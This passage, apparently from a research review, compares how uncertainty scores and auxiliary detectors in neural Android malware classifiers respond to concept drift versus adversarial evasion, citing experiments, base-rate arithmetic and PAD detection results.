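Doan and colleagues tested drift and evasion separately on malware. For drift, they trained Bayesian networks on the Drebin collection, whose malware dates from 2010 to 2012, and scored 1,000 malicious apps from 2022 and 2023, taken from AndroZoo. They report that uncertainty reveals the shift, especially when they measure it by predictive entropy. They show this in a plot and give no AUROC or other number.

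The ten-year gap makes this an easy test, and Doan and colleagues mention no benign apps from 2022 and 2023. If new benign apps received equally high uncertainty scores, the score would indicate an app's date but not whether its label was wrong. The scores also aren't directly comparable with those from the evasion tests, because those tests used models trained on apps from 2017 and 2018 and compared altered malware only with benign apps.

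With Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), uncertainty was high on evasion samples in one experiment and rose on drifted malware in the other. If mutual information rises on both, a high value shows that a file is unfamiliar, but not whether it has drifted or is an evasion sample.

### Four possible outcomes

Drifted files and evasion samples can each get high or low uncertainty scores, which gives four cases. The last column lists the closest experimental result for each case. In each result, the drift and evasion tests used detectors trained on different data, so the match is only approximate.

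| Drifted files | Evasion samples | What a single threshold can separate | Closest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | Uncertain | Both groups from ordinary files, but not from each other | SVGD in Doan and colleagues |
| Confident | Confident | Nothing | Ensemble version of DeepDrebin in Li and colleagues, stronger attack |
| Uncertain | Confident | Drifted files from the rest; evasion samples stay among ordinary files | Variational version of DeepDrebin in Li and colleagues, stronger attack |
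| Confident | Uncertain | Evasion samples from the rest; drifted files stay among ordinary files | None |

A threshold can separate the two groups only in the last two cases, and a high score indicates drift in one and evasion in the other. In the third case, the AUROC between the groups would be close to 0, so the score would separate them almost perfectly. But an operator who took high uncertainty as a sign of attack would investigate the drifted files and accept the evasion samples.

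Which case applies also depends on the attack, so an operator can't establish it once and rely on it. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which covers image classifiers, similarly reports that adversarial images can lie among uncertain inputs or among inputs unlike the training data, depending on how the attacker makes them. They can also lie in small pockets inside the region of the wrong class, where training data are sparse.

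### Plotting two scores

Two files can have the same predictive entropy for different reasons. Plotting expected entropy against mutual information would show the difference. *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (2020) similarly plots a measure of total uncertainty against a measure of how spread out a Prior Network's distribution over predictions is. Its networks separated inputs unlike the training data from both correctly and wrongly classified familiar inputs. That comparison did not include adversarial inputs.

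For malware, the plot would help if drift mainly raised expected entropy and evasion mainly raised mutual information. Some results hint at this. Yumlembam and colleagues found expected entropy among the most helpful scores on packed Windows programs, and networks tend to disagree about evasion samples near the decision boundary. But nobody has shown both patterns in one detector, and other results suggest that the two scores rise and fall together, in which case one score gives most of the information. Li and colleagues found that entropy and disagreement were closely related on apps from a new source. In Doan and colleagues' evasion tests, entropy and mutual information gave similar AUROCs for the two best methods.

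An attacker can also influence a file's uncertainty score. In the earlier invented example, two networks' malware probabilities fall at different rates as the attacker changes an app.

| Changes | Average malware probability | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 24 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The label is "benign" in all three rows, but the position on the plot moves from the uncertain region back to the corner where ordinary files lie. A drifted app could also be in any of these positions. An attacker who can compute both scores can choose among them, so the position is weak evidence of whether a file has drifted or was made to evade detection.

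### Drifted files outnumber evasion samples

Even a score that responds more strongly to evasion than to drift would flag more drifted files than evasion samples, because drifted files are so much more common. Suppose that 100,000 incoming files include 10,000 drifted files and 100 evasion samples, and that the detector flags 60% of the drifted files and 90% of the evasion samples. It then flags 6,000 drifted files and 90 evasion samples, so evasion samples make up about 1.5% of these 6,090 files. Any ordinary files it flags would lower that share further.

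Bayes' rule shows what a better score would have to achieve:

odds of evasion among flagged files = (0.1/10) × (90/60) = 0.015.

Before a file is flagged, the odds that it is an evasion sample rather than a drifted file are 1 to 100, and the flag multiplies those odds by only 1.5. For half of the flagged files to be evasion samples, the factor would have to be 100. To reach that factor, a detector that flags 90% of evasion samples could flag no more than 0.9% of drifted files.

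A second check could raise the share of evasion samples among the flagged files. Suppose it selects 90% of the flagged evasion samples and 5% of the flagged drifted files. That leaves 81 evasion samples and 300 drifted files, so evasion samples make up 21% of the files selected. This works only if the check selects few drifted files. If it selected 60% of them, the share would be only 2.2%.

### Some drift is evasion

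The 0.1% figure depends on being able to count the evasion samples, but the boundary between evasion and drift is blurred. Malware authors have long used encryption and obfuscation to get past antivirus products. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) points out that natural change in malware is mixed with deliberate attempts to avoid automated detection, and cites the term "adversarial concept drift" for this mixture.

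A score computed from a file's contents cannot always tell a drifted file from an evasion sample, because the two can be identical and differ only in the malware author's intent. Suppose an author encrypts part of an app to get past scanners that search for known byte sequences. For a neural network trained on older apps, the result is a drifted sample, because the author was not trying to fool that kind of detector. If another author makes the same change to fool the neural network, the result is an evasion sample.

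The same study uses this overlap to prepare for drift. It tries to predict future malware with two methods. One makes small changes to the features of known malware until the classifier no longer detects it, and the other trains a generative network to imitate past changes. The first method treats evasion samples as forecasts of drift, on the reasoning that malware authors will adapt to the detector.

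The overlap also limits what the three-group test can establish. Researchers know which files they altered themselves, but files collected in the wild rarely come with evidence of their author's intention. A "drifted" group from later years may therefore contain evasion samples, and an AUROC of 0.5 could partly reflect this mixing.

### Adding a second detector

Some systems add a separate detector for altered files. In *PAD*, it works alongside the malware detector as follows:

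- If the second detector's score is at or below its threshold, the malware detector's label stands.
- If the score is above the threshold and the label is "malicious", the label also stands.
- If the score is above the threshold and the label is "benign", the system answers "not sure" and calls for further analysis.

Analysts therefore receive only files that would otherwise pass as benign. The study compared five second detectors on the Drebin collection, setting each threshold to flag 5% of validation files:

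- A density model estimates how common a file's internal features are among ordinary files.
- A layer-analysis detector learns how the network's internal features differ between ordinary and altered malware.
- An extra-class detector gives the malware network a third output, for altered files.
- A noise-trained detector learns to tell ordinary feature vectors from copies in which at least half the entries have been set to their maximum.
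- PAD's own version also starts from noise, but trains both detectors on altered malware that tries to fool the two at once.

The table shows the percentage of malware each system caught, counting "not sure" as a catch. The last column shows the results when the large-change attack was repeated to target both detectors.

| Second detector | Unaltered malware | Large changes, second detector ignored | Small changes, second detector ignored | Attack on both detectors |
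|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density model | 96.3 | 96.5 | 32.1 | 0.2 |
| Layer analysis | 96.8 | 96.8 | 27.8 | 0 |
| Extra class | 97.0 | 29.6 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Noise-trained | 96.6 | 96.6 | 32.4 | 0.1 |
| PAD | 97.6 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 89.1 |

The density model caught large changes and missed most small ones. Uncertainty scores tend to miss large changes instead, since they are highest near the decision boundary and can fall to almost zero far beyond it. Using both might catch more evasion samples than either alone, but *PAD* did not test that combination. The last column also gives reason for caution, because four of the five systems caught almost nothing once the attack accounted for the second detector.

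PAD's resistance came with a higher false-positive rate on unaltered Drebin apps, 2.36% compared with 0.45% for the plain network. It was also weaker against an attacker who made malware resemble benign apps and could query both detectors. In the strongest version of that attack, PAD caught 74% of the malware on Drebin and 54% on Malscan, a second collection.

These results do not show whether the second detectors would wrongly flag drifted files, because the study split both collections at random, so training and test files came from the same years. There is reason to expect false alarms, since a density model flags whatever is rare among its training files, and a new app that uses new Android functions is rare in the same sense as an altered one. A detector trained on altered malware is more likely to tell the two apart because it can learn what the alterations look like, but ordinary new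 malware may contain similar features.

PAD's second detector flagged even ordinary malware. When the researchers discarded every file above its threshold, F1 on the remaining Drebin apps fell from 90.8% with a threshold that flagged 1% of validation files to 79.5% with one that flagged 10%. They attribute this drop to the second detector giving unaltered malware higher scores than benign apps. Malscan contains apps from 2011 to 2018, so splitting it by date instead of at random would show how many drifted files each second detector flags.
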